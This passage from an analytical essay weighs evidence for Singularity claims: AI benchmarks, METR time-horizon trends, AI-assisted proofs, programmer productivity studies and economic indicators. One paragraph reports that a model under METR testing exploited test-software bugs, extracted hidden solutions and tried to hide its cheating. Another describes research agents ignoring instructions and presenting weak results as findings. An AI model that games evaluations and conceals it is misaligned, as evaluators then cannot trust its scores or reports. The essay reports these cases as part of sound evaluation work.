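Williams thinks the advocates have forecast AI capabilities better than many of their critics, and the Olympiad result and Kokotajlo's first scenario support him. But both concern what AI can do, while the boldest Singularity claims are about what happens to research and society afterwards. A forecaster who was right about the Olympiad is only slightly more credible on how fast those changes will come.

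Kurzweil's record suggests that the same person can be good at one kind of forecasting and bad at another. He did comparatively well on software and badly on what people would wear, touch and use every day. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant relation between how accurately participants in its 2022 tournament answered the questions that have since been resolved and their views on long-run risk. This is the most direct evidence available, but it is limited because the resolved questions covered only a few years.

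In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander treats the arrival of highly capable AI and its spread through the economy as separate forecasts. Computers spread slowly because each company needed technicians, security experts and specialised software. A sufficiently capable AI could do all that work itself and plan the staff training, so he expects it to spread faster. His strongest reason to expect a delay is regulation, which accounts for much of the probability he gives to a gap of more than three years between the two. Skill at predicting AI test scores does not help predict regulatory decisions, such as those of a medical licensing board.

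Some forecasts about society can soon be checked against outcomes, as the Olympiad forecasts were. Portfolio reports that the institute's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median answer is 10%.

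## Tests of what present AI systems can do

Forecasts about AI depend partly on how capable it already is. Developers and outside groups measure this with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that they give to each new model. Benchmark scores are relevant to the second and third component claims, that machines can match people at most intellectual work and that they can do AI research with little human help. But no benchmark covers most intellectual work, so a score supports these claims only if models that do well on the test also do well on work the test leaves out.

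Suppose a machine that could do most research would pass a given test 95% of the time, and a machine good only at that kind of problem would pass it 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.6 to 1 in favour of the broader machine after a pass, but 8 to 1 in favour of the narrower one after a failure. This is why Deep Blue's victory at chess proved so little about general intelligence. A pass counts for more when the same system passes many unrelated tests. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) notes that older benchmarks compared specialised programs with ordinary people, while newer ones compare general-purpose systems with experts.

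### Three tests that AI quickly outgrew

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, reported that the best score rose from about 10% to about 25% between January and October 2025. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and it later solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores could no longer distinguish between the best models.

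The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026. If the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had errors, and no model could get those right, the best early score on the remaining problems was only about 9%. So the corrections explain very little of the rise.

ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a rule changes them, then has to apply the rule to a new grid. The best public systems scored in single digits when the test came out in March 2025, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% in February 2026. ARC-AGI-3, released the following month, uses small interactive worlds with no instructions, so the solver has to discover the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them, but the best AI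 score at release was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on September 3.

The same model also scored 99.9% that day. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the test to the model, carries out its moves and manages what it can remember. The foundation gives every company's model the same standard harness, which produced the 62.7%. The higher score came from a second harness that uses memory-management features OpenAI designed. The standard score is the right one for comparing models, but the higher score is a better guide to what the model can do with a good harness, provided that OpenAI didn't design the features around this kind of puzzle.

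Scores like these make progress look more sudden than it is. If the problems in a test are about equally hard, a steadily improving model will fail nearly all of them for a long time and then pass nearly all within a few months. Companies also work hard to do well on the tests that people talk about. The foundation said it was not claiming Astra had human-level general intelligence.

### Measuring tasks by how long people take

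METR's time horizon avoids part of this problem by using tasks that range from seconds to many hours. The non-profit gets most of its money from philanthropies, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times. METR then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the task's length. One can write the curve as

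P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the bracket equals 2 and the chance is 50%. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two points make b about 0.6, which gives these predictions:

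| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The curve falls slowly as tasks get longer, so this model would sometimes finish a week's work but would fail one in five tasks of just over an hour. The same curve puts the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. METR doesn't report that figure because measuring it would require a great many very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result.

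A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI can work alone, as people often assume. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that an AI has an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest.

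### How fast the time horizon has grown

*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates for most of the models in the next table. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Metavert. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the news site The Information.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
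|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

METR originally found that the horizon doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. The pace then increased, and *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay from early 2026, put the doubling time at about three and a half months for models released since 2024. It predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly expanding one kind of training and couldn't do so for much longer.

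That slowdown had not appeared by November 20, when METR published new results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months. If that continued, AI would reach tasks of 2,000 hours, or one working year, around May 2028. With the old doubling time of seven months, it would reach them around the end of 2029.

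The growth surprised people who follow the measurements closely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she considered that guess much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

### What can go wrong with the measurement

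The estimates for the newest models are the least certain. Metavert gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers about a year of progress. The interval is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so there were few failures from which to estimate its limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in that suite were 16 hours or longer, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Cotra adds that METR more often has to guess how long the longest tasks would take a person.

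Between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 two months later, the 50% horizon doubled from 5.9 hours to 12, but the 80% horizon rose only from 66 minutes to 70. Some of METR's staff suspected that noise had inflated the 50% figures. In the chart that Naam reproduces, the 80% horizon then rose to four hours with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major model. One model's results in February were probably too little evidence for a conclusion in either direction.

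Changing the tasks also changes the results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first suite and about 3 hours on the larger one. METR (2026) found that most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, so the trend held. But November's figures again depend on new tasks, so the difference between 12 hours on one suite and a working week on another is not a precise measurement.

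Cheating can distort a result much more. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test software, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. The Decoder reports that the model's 50% horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated. The two figures differ by more than four doublings, or well over a year of progress at the current rate. METR considered neither figure reliable. Software and human reviewers look for such runs, but a model that cheats more skilfully would be harder to catch, and its score would be too high.

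Even an accurate time horizon covers only certain kinds of work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic check at the end, whereas most jobs require people to work with others and often to decide what the task is. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. In another METR study, maintainers of software projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and would have rejected about half of them.

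The comparison with people also makes the AI look more capable, because METR's human testers are new to each task, like a freelancer in the first week of a job. An employee who knows the code can be much faster, perhaps ten times faster, so a "working week" on METR's scale may take such an employee half a day. This may partly explain why OpenAI's agents complete only 46% of the company's internal research tasks that take two to four hours, by its own estimate in *Research acceleration* (2026).

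None of these problems is enough to produce the upward trend by itself. A constant bias, such as one caused by slow human testers, makes every horizon too long by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would be wrong only if the bias grew, for example if companies trained their models more and more on work that a computer can mark. Companies do train heavily on such work, so the trend is much better established for well-defined programming tasks than for office work or research in general.

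### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines the results of many tests, which is another way to deal with saturation. Epoch AI estimates how hard each test is and how able each model is, choosing the estimates that together best predict the scores. The index can then place a model that took only new, hard tests on the same scale as an old one that took easy tests.

GPT-4 scored 125.8 on this index in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months and by 24.7 in the next 21. Epoch AI dates the speedup to April 2024 and estimates that progress has been about 90% faster since then. The speedup fits the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step. The model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever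 led to the right ones. Bengio and colleagues write that reasoning models improved largely without bigger training runs.

OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch AI's version since late 2024, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If AI were strongly speeding up its own development, the index should rise at an increasing rate, and so far any acceleration has been slight. But the index would also rise steadily if AI's help had grown just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research, so it can't settle the fourth claim.

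Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling about every 4.3 months, close to METR's figure. This agreement makes it unlikely that METR's choice of tasks produced the whole trend. It is weaker evidence about work outside such tests, because most of the benchmarks in the index also have answers that a computer can mark.

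### Proofs that anyone can check

In autumn 2026 AI systems produced results that don't have these flaws. Nobody can leak the answer to an unsolved mathematical problem, and mathematicians chose the hardest ones long before the AI companies existed. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven of them, and mathematicians had solved only one of the seven before 2026.

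On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for the flow of fluids can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof and a version for Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and found the solution after 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17. The proof uses a smooth outside force that pushes the fluid, which the Clay Mathematics Institute's wording of the problem allows, although a breakdown without any force would be a stronger result.

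On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for any person to read in full. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a paper that claims solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force.

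Anthropic had sold its shares to the public one day earlier, but anyone with enough computing power can check the proof. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows logically from the axioms or from something already proved, so the result of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether they understood it.

A successful check guarantees only that the code proves the statement in the file. Someone could title a file "Goldbach's conjecture" (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) but prove it only for even numbers up to 1,000, and Lean would accept the proof. An author could also add an unproved assumption that makes the theorem easy. So people have to compare the formal statement with the original problem and look for extra assumptions. The checking program could also have a bug.

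People outside Anthropic had checked Alpöge's formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis by early December. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, more than a year before the proof existed, so Alpöge couldn't have shaped the statement to suit his argument. On November 21 the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, the organisations that develop Lean and its library, certified the statement and the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's statement. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that the checkers compiled all 175,187 files, found no additional assumptions and ran several proof-checking programs written in different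 ways. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

Some news reports were out of date. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* stated that nobody outside the two teams had reported confirming that either proof addressed the real problem. The joint statement had already confirmed this for the Riemann hypothesis. The article was right about the November paper on Navier–Stokes, whose proof also depends on a numerical certificate that was still unreleased. The joint statement covers only the classical Riemann hypothesis, although Alpöge also claims a more general version.

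Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that OpenAI's September proof was technically correct, but found the 166-page manuscript very hard to learn from. The Clay Institute had not decided whether to pay a prize for the Riemann proof. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the delay doesn't imply doubt about the proof.

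### How much of the work was the machine's

Lean can't check who had the ideas, so outsiders have to rely on Alpöge's account. He says that he chose the approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, supplying key steps he doesn't yet fully understand. Outsiders can be fairly sure, though, that a machine wrote most of the code, because 17 million lines in six weeks is about 400,000 a day. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes how earlier projects of this kind needed teams of volunteers, even when a person had already found the proof.

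It is also unclear how new the ideas in the proof are. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics, or an unexpected connection between two old ones. If the proof contains either, that would be strong evidence of originality, but specialists are still reading it. Meanwhile, Alessandro Masullo has released an incomplete draft of a proof that he worked on for nearly 12 years without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* puts the draft at 900 pages. If his proof holds up, one very persistent person could solve the problem without AI, but Claude still helped to solve it in six weeks.

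A proof also gives no success rate. METR counts failures as well as successes, but a company can try a hundred famous problems and announce only the two it solved. These results show that AI can sometimes do mathematics at the highest level, but not how often or at what cost. A proof is still better evidence for the second component claim than any benchmark score, at least for one kind of intellectual work, because hardly anyone would have expected a system with only shallow abilities to produce one.

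### From mathematics to AI research

Yudkowsky compared the Riemann proof to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium. But Understanding AI raises the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Both fields let a model try millions of ideas and check immediately which ones work. AI research allows this only in part, because large experiments are slow and someone has to decide which ideas are worth testing that way.

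METR tested AI models on a small piece of real AI research, speeding up the training of a small language model. The task comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two of the six AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made the volunteers' March 2026 version about 1% and 1.5% faster, and that the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original. The gains are small, but experts had already improved the program 78 times, and the models are weaker than those of late 2026.

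On November 20, the day of the Riemann proof, METR published results that included tasks requiring judgement. In one task, AI models designed new tests of AI systems, an ordinary part of AI research. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

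These are only two tasks, and human graders may be stricter than automated ones. But the tasks test the part of the third claim that programming benchmarks leave out. An AI that can prove a famous conjecture but can't design a useful experiment could greatly speed up research, though people would still have to choose what it works on, as Alpöge did with Claude.

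## Measured effects on programmers, science and the economy

A test score measures what an AI system can do by itself. People who use the system at work also have to explain the task, check the answer and fit it into the rest of their work, which reduces how much they gain from it. Most studies of these gains cover programmers, because they took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records.

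### The trial that found a slowdown

In the best-known experiment, AI slowed experienced programmers, who took 19% longer on tasks where they could use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 pieces of real work, about two hours each, on software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through a code editor called Cursor.

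Without random assignment, programmers would have used AI on the tasks that suited it, which would have made it look better than it was. Many earlier studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can increase just by writing longer code. METR avoided this by defining the tasks in advance and measuring how long they took.

The programmers didn't notice the slowdown. They had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. METR also asked specialists in economics and machine learning to predict the result, and they expected reductions of nearly 40%.

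Sixteen people is a small sample, and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower. The projects were also hard for AI, averaging over a million lines of code with strict standards, and the programmers knew them very well. Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to other settings or later models. The models in the trial are now several generations old, so the 19% figure is very weak evidence about the tools of late 2026.

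METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first experiment now took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers these data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

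An experiment can understate the time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. In an invented example, a programmer has eight tasks that each take 10 hours without AI and 9.5 with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 80, a reduction of a third. If the programmer submits only the first eight tasks, the experiment finds a reduction of 5%.

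METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 20% speed-up using assumptions that deliberately favoured a large effect. AI was probably helping these programmers by the end of 2025, but nobody knows by how much. Measuring the effect will get harder as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

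The first trial is still the best evidence on how far to trust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. The programmers thought their tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, but they took 1.19 times as long, so the estimates were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. If the technical workers who reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold in METR's 2026 survey were wrong by the same factor, their real results ranged from a slight loss to a gain of about a third. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported would shrink to about 2.7-fold. The error may well differ with other people and better tools, but a reported gain of less than 1.5-fold could easily be no gain at all. A fourfold gain is less likely to be entirely a mistake. METR calls surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence.

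### From code to finished software

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of pull requests, sets of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review and add to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 programmers at the company. The average rose from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

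AI doesn't explain the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They estimated that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods gave estimates of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. The programmers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the true effect remains uncertain.

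There is little sign that the programmers hit their numerical target without doing more work. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so they weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44% in newer code but only 12% in code from before 2022, and the 12% was too small to distinguish from chance. This difference may partly explain why METR found no benefit in large, old projects.

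The extra code doubled the number of pull requests per reviewer. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI programs did much of the reviewing instead. The company didn't undo changes any more often than before, so quality probably didn't collapse. But He and colleagues had no measure of what the added code was worth.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks programmers' work closer to the point where it reaches users. It compares more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, with similar programmers from a year earlier. The table shows the effect of adopting three successive kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

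| What they counted | With AI, as a multiple of the level without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Depending on which row they cite, someone could truthfully report that AI had increased programmers' output by 1,630% or by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. At that elasticity, if the two mattered equally at some stage, unlimited AI output would raise that stage's output by only 26%. The agents reduce this problem by also doing some of the later work.

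A new app isn't worth much if nobody uses it. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps has grown in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which includes nearly all the code behind AI research.

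The share of code that AI writes is an even poorer guide to uplift. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised programmers' output, measured in code contributions, by only 3.6%. Programmers would presumably have written much of that code themselves in not much more time.

These results support the direction of the fourth component claim, that AI research done by machines speeds up AI progress, at least if research depends partly on programming. They also suggest the speed-up is much smaller than the increase in the amount of code produced.

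### AI agents with a whole research project

The third component claim is that machines can do the research with little human help. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an AI agent. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote each original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

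The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors'. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. They also ignored instructions, including the paper's length limit.

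Two failures are too few to establish a failure rate. An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan, who also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, might have expected this result. But the AI reviewers never accepted a draft either, in dozens of rounds, so human prejudice can't fully explain the rejections.

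How the agents failed is more informative than the two grades. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. In METR's test in November, AI models designed experiments that none of METR's researchers found useful. This also suggests that the weakness is in judgement. Companies can replace all the models tested within months, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer ones.

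### Whether discoveries are coming faster

If AI is speeding up research, the overall rate of discovery should be rising, regardless of who gets credit for each discovery. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries to check whether the pace changed around January 2026. AI agents gathered the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that it probably still contains some mistakes.

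The clearest change is in computer security. The table compares the number of newly disclosed security flaws in four widely used sets of software.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026, up to | Share credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (August 5) | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 1% |

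The low percentages for Firefox and Microsoft could mean that people used AI without saying so, or that fear of AI-assisted attacks made everyone search harder. A rise in reported flaws doesn't necessarily mean a proportionate rise in danger. In the first half of 2026, the number of reported flaws rose by 45% over the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to be using rose by 10%. Attacks often come months after a flaw becomes public, so the second figure may catch up.

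The number of new papers in combinatorics, a field of mathematics, roughly doubled between January and July 2026. That could mean more discoveries or just more papers. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers in a large online archive didn't contain more theorems, tables or figures than before. Output per author had risen, but mostly because each paper had more authors. If two pairs of researchers who would have written one paper per pair instead write the same two papers as a team of four, each person's publication count doubles but the amount of research stays the same.

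Lists of famous open problems are a better measure, because mathematicians wrote them before AI could solve anything on them. On five such lists, METR found three problems that AI had helped to solve in 2026, one only partly, and called this weak evidence of acceleration. The evidence became much stronger in the autumn. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared within eleven weeks of each other. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium problems in about 26 years. At that rate, the probability of two or more solutions in a given year is about 1 in 1,400, so chance is a very poor explanation if both results hold up.

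METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, which matter most to an intelligence explosion because better ones can feed back into AI. It looked at seven long-running records, including the NanoGPT speedrun. Improvements to the chess program Stockfish, for example, have added about 50 rating points a year since 2013. AI has contributed to two of the seven records and holds the latest record in a contest to train a small image classifier quickly, but its contributions weren't unusually large by historical standards.

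METR calls this something of a puzzle, since AI has done well on many individual optimisation problems. People may have spent far more on searching for security flaws than on improving chess programs. Some of the algorithms may also be close to the best possible, which would hide any gain in the researchers' ability. The most important explanation is that AI companies have good reason to keep better training methods secret, so the public records could stay flat while progress inside the companies accelerated.

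### Nordhaus's tests

The sixth component claim includes a transformation of the world that should eventually appear in economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what signs to look for. He defines a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year. Growth in rich countries is normally about 2%.

In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computers and software, which he calls information capital, can replace labour and other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, production shifts towards the input that is improving fastest, and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, the scarce inputs limit growth, and better computers eventually make no difference to it. With an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that makes capital 10% more productive each year, growth explodes after about 70 years.

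Nordhaus derived five tests from this model and added a sixth for errors in the statistics. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of them with American data. The last column shows its ratings from July 2026.

| What would point towards a singularity | Nordhaus, with data to about 2015 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | Ambiguous: elasticity near 1 | Left out: hard to estimate |
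| Productivity grows faster and faster | No: growth peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
| Owners of capital get a rising share of income | Yes, but a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | No | Left out: could go either way |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but over a century away | One strong and two mild |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | No | Left out: hard to measure |

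Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He estimated that it was "a century away" by extending a linear trend. Capital's share of income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year, and at that rate it would reach 80%, the level at which growth takes off in his model, around 2100. His conclusion about 2015 is sound, but his date is a weak forecast because it assumes that nothing will accelerate, which is the point people disagree about.

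The Stanford tracker has 12 indicators, including interest rates and energy use. It rates six as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence of a transformation, and finds "no decisive evidence" overall. An indicator counts as mild evidence if it is higher than 80% of the values expected from its history before 2020, and as strong evidence if it is higher than 95% of them. Chance alone would put two or three of the 12 in those categories. Six is more than that, but the method compares each indicator with its level in 2010, so one that has been rising for decades can count as strong evidence even if AI did not contribute to the rise. Both of the strong indicators are continuing long upward trends.

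Some economists already see a change in productivity. Fortune (2026) reported in February that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025, and that AI might be entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve, in which a new technology first lowers measured productivity, while companies reorganise around it, and later raises it. The Stanford tracker shows no break in labour productivity. These accounts are compatible because annual productivity growth varies so much that it can double and still be within its normal range.

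AI was also probably used too little to have caused much of the rise. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimates that about 36% of people used generative AI at the end of 2025, up from 30% a year earlier, but that only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. The share of working hours that involved it rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. If AI made people 30% more productive in the additional 1.6% of hours, total output rose by about 0.5%. That would be a respectable contribution to growth, but it is hard to detect in national statistics and far below 20% a year.

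### Whether economic data would show an explosion late

People who expect an intelligence explosion can reply that none of this counts against their view. In Good's version, the economy need not change much until machines can take over the research. The first effects would be inside a few companies, and other industries would need time to use the results. *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, so his tests don't test for machines improving machines.

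If AI added 0.1 percentage points to economic growth in 2025 and its contribution doubled every year, it would add 0.2 points in 2026, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary variation. It would add 3.2 points in 2030 and more than 20 in 2033. An economist who waited for clear evidence in the growth figures would have only a few years' warning of growth that fast.

But if the statistics would look normal whether or not an explosion was coming, the productivity figures for 2025 are no evidence for the Singularity either, and Stripe's count of new companies isn't much stronger evidence. The reply also suits Good's version of the Singularity better than Kurzweil's. As the Foundation for American Innovation notes, Kurzweil's argument implies that income growth should speed up on the way to the Singularity. Productivity in the United States grew faster in the 1950s than it has since 2000,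 which raises doubts about the century of smooth acceleration he describes.

Some economic data should also change before output does. Real interest rates should rise, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. The Stanford tracker now counts interest rates as mild evidence, whereas an earlier version from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab counted them as neutral. Government borrowing can also raise rates, so this is only a weak sign. Investment is another early indicator. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate from the spending plans of the five largest US technology companies that a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. That figure reflects what the companies are betting on, and companies have built too much before.

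The delay is much shorter for the discovery records. A better training method can set a new record in the NanoGPT speedrun within days, without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise. So the lack of acceleration in algorithms up to August 2026 is harder to dismiss than the lack of acceleration in national productivity. The main possible explanation is that the progress is happening in private, which outsiders can check only if AI companies open their records.

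## Company records of AI doing AI research

AI companies know which of their ideas came from a person, how much computing power each experiment used, and how often an AI agent failed at its task. Anyone judging the third, fourth and fifth component claims needs these facts, because those claims are about what happens inside a research laboratory. Outsiders see only the finished models and the figures the companies choose to publish.

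Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up their research. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its AI is improving itself. But the same companies have written safety policies with thresholds for this kind of speed-up. Admitting to crossing one invites demands for stronger safeguards, so a company benefits if the speed-up looks small in a safety report.

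### Code that Claude writes and research that it leads

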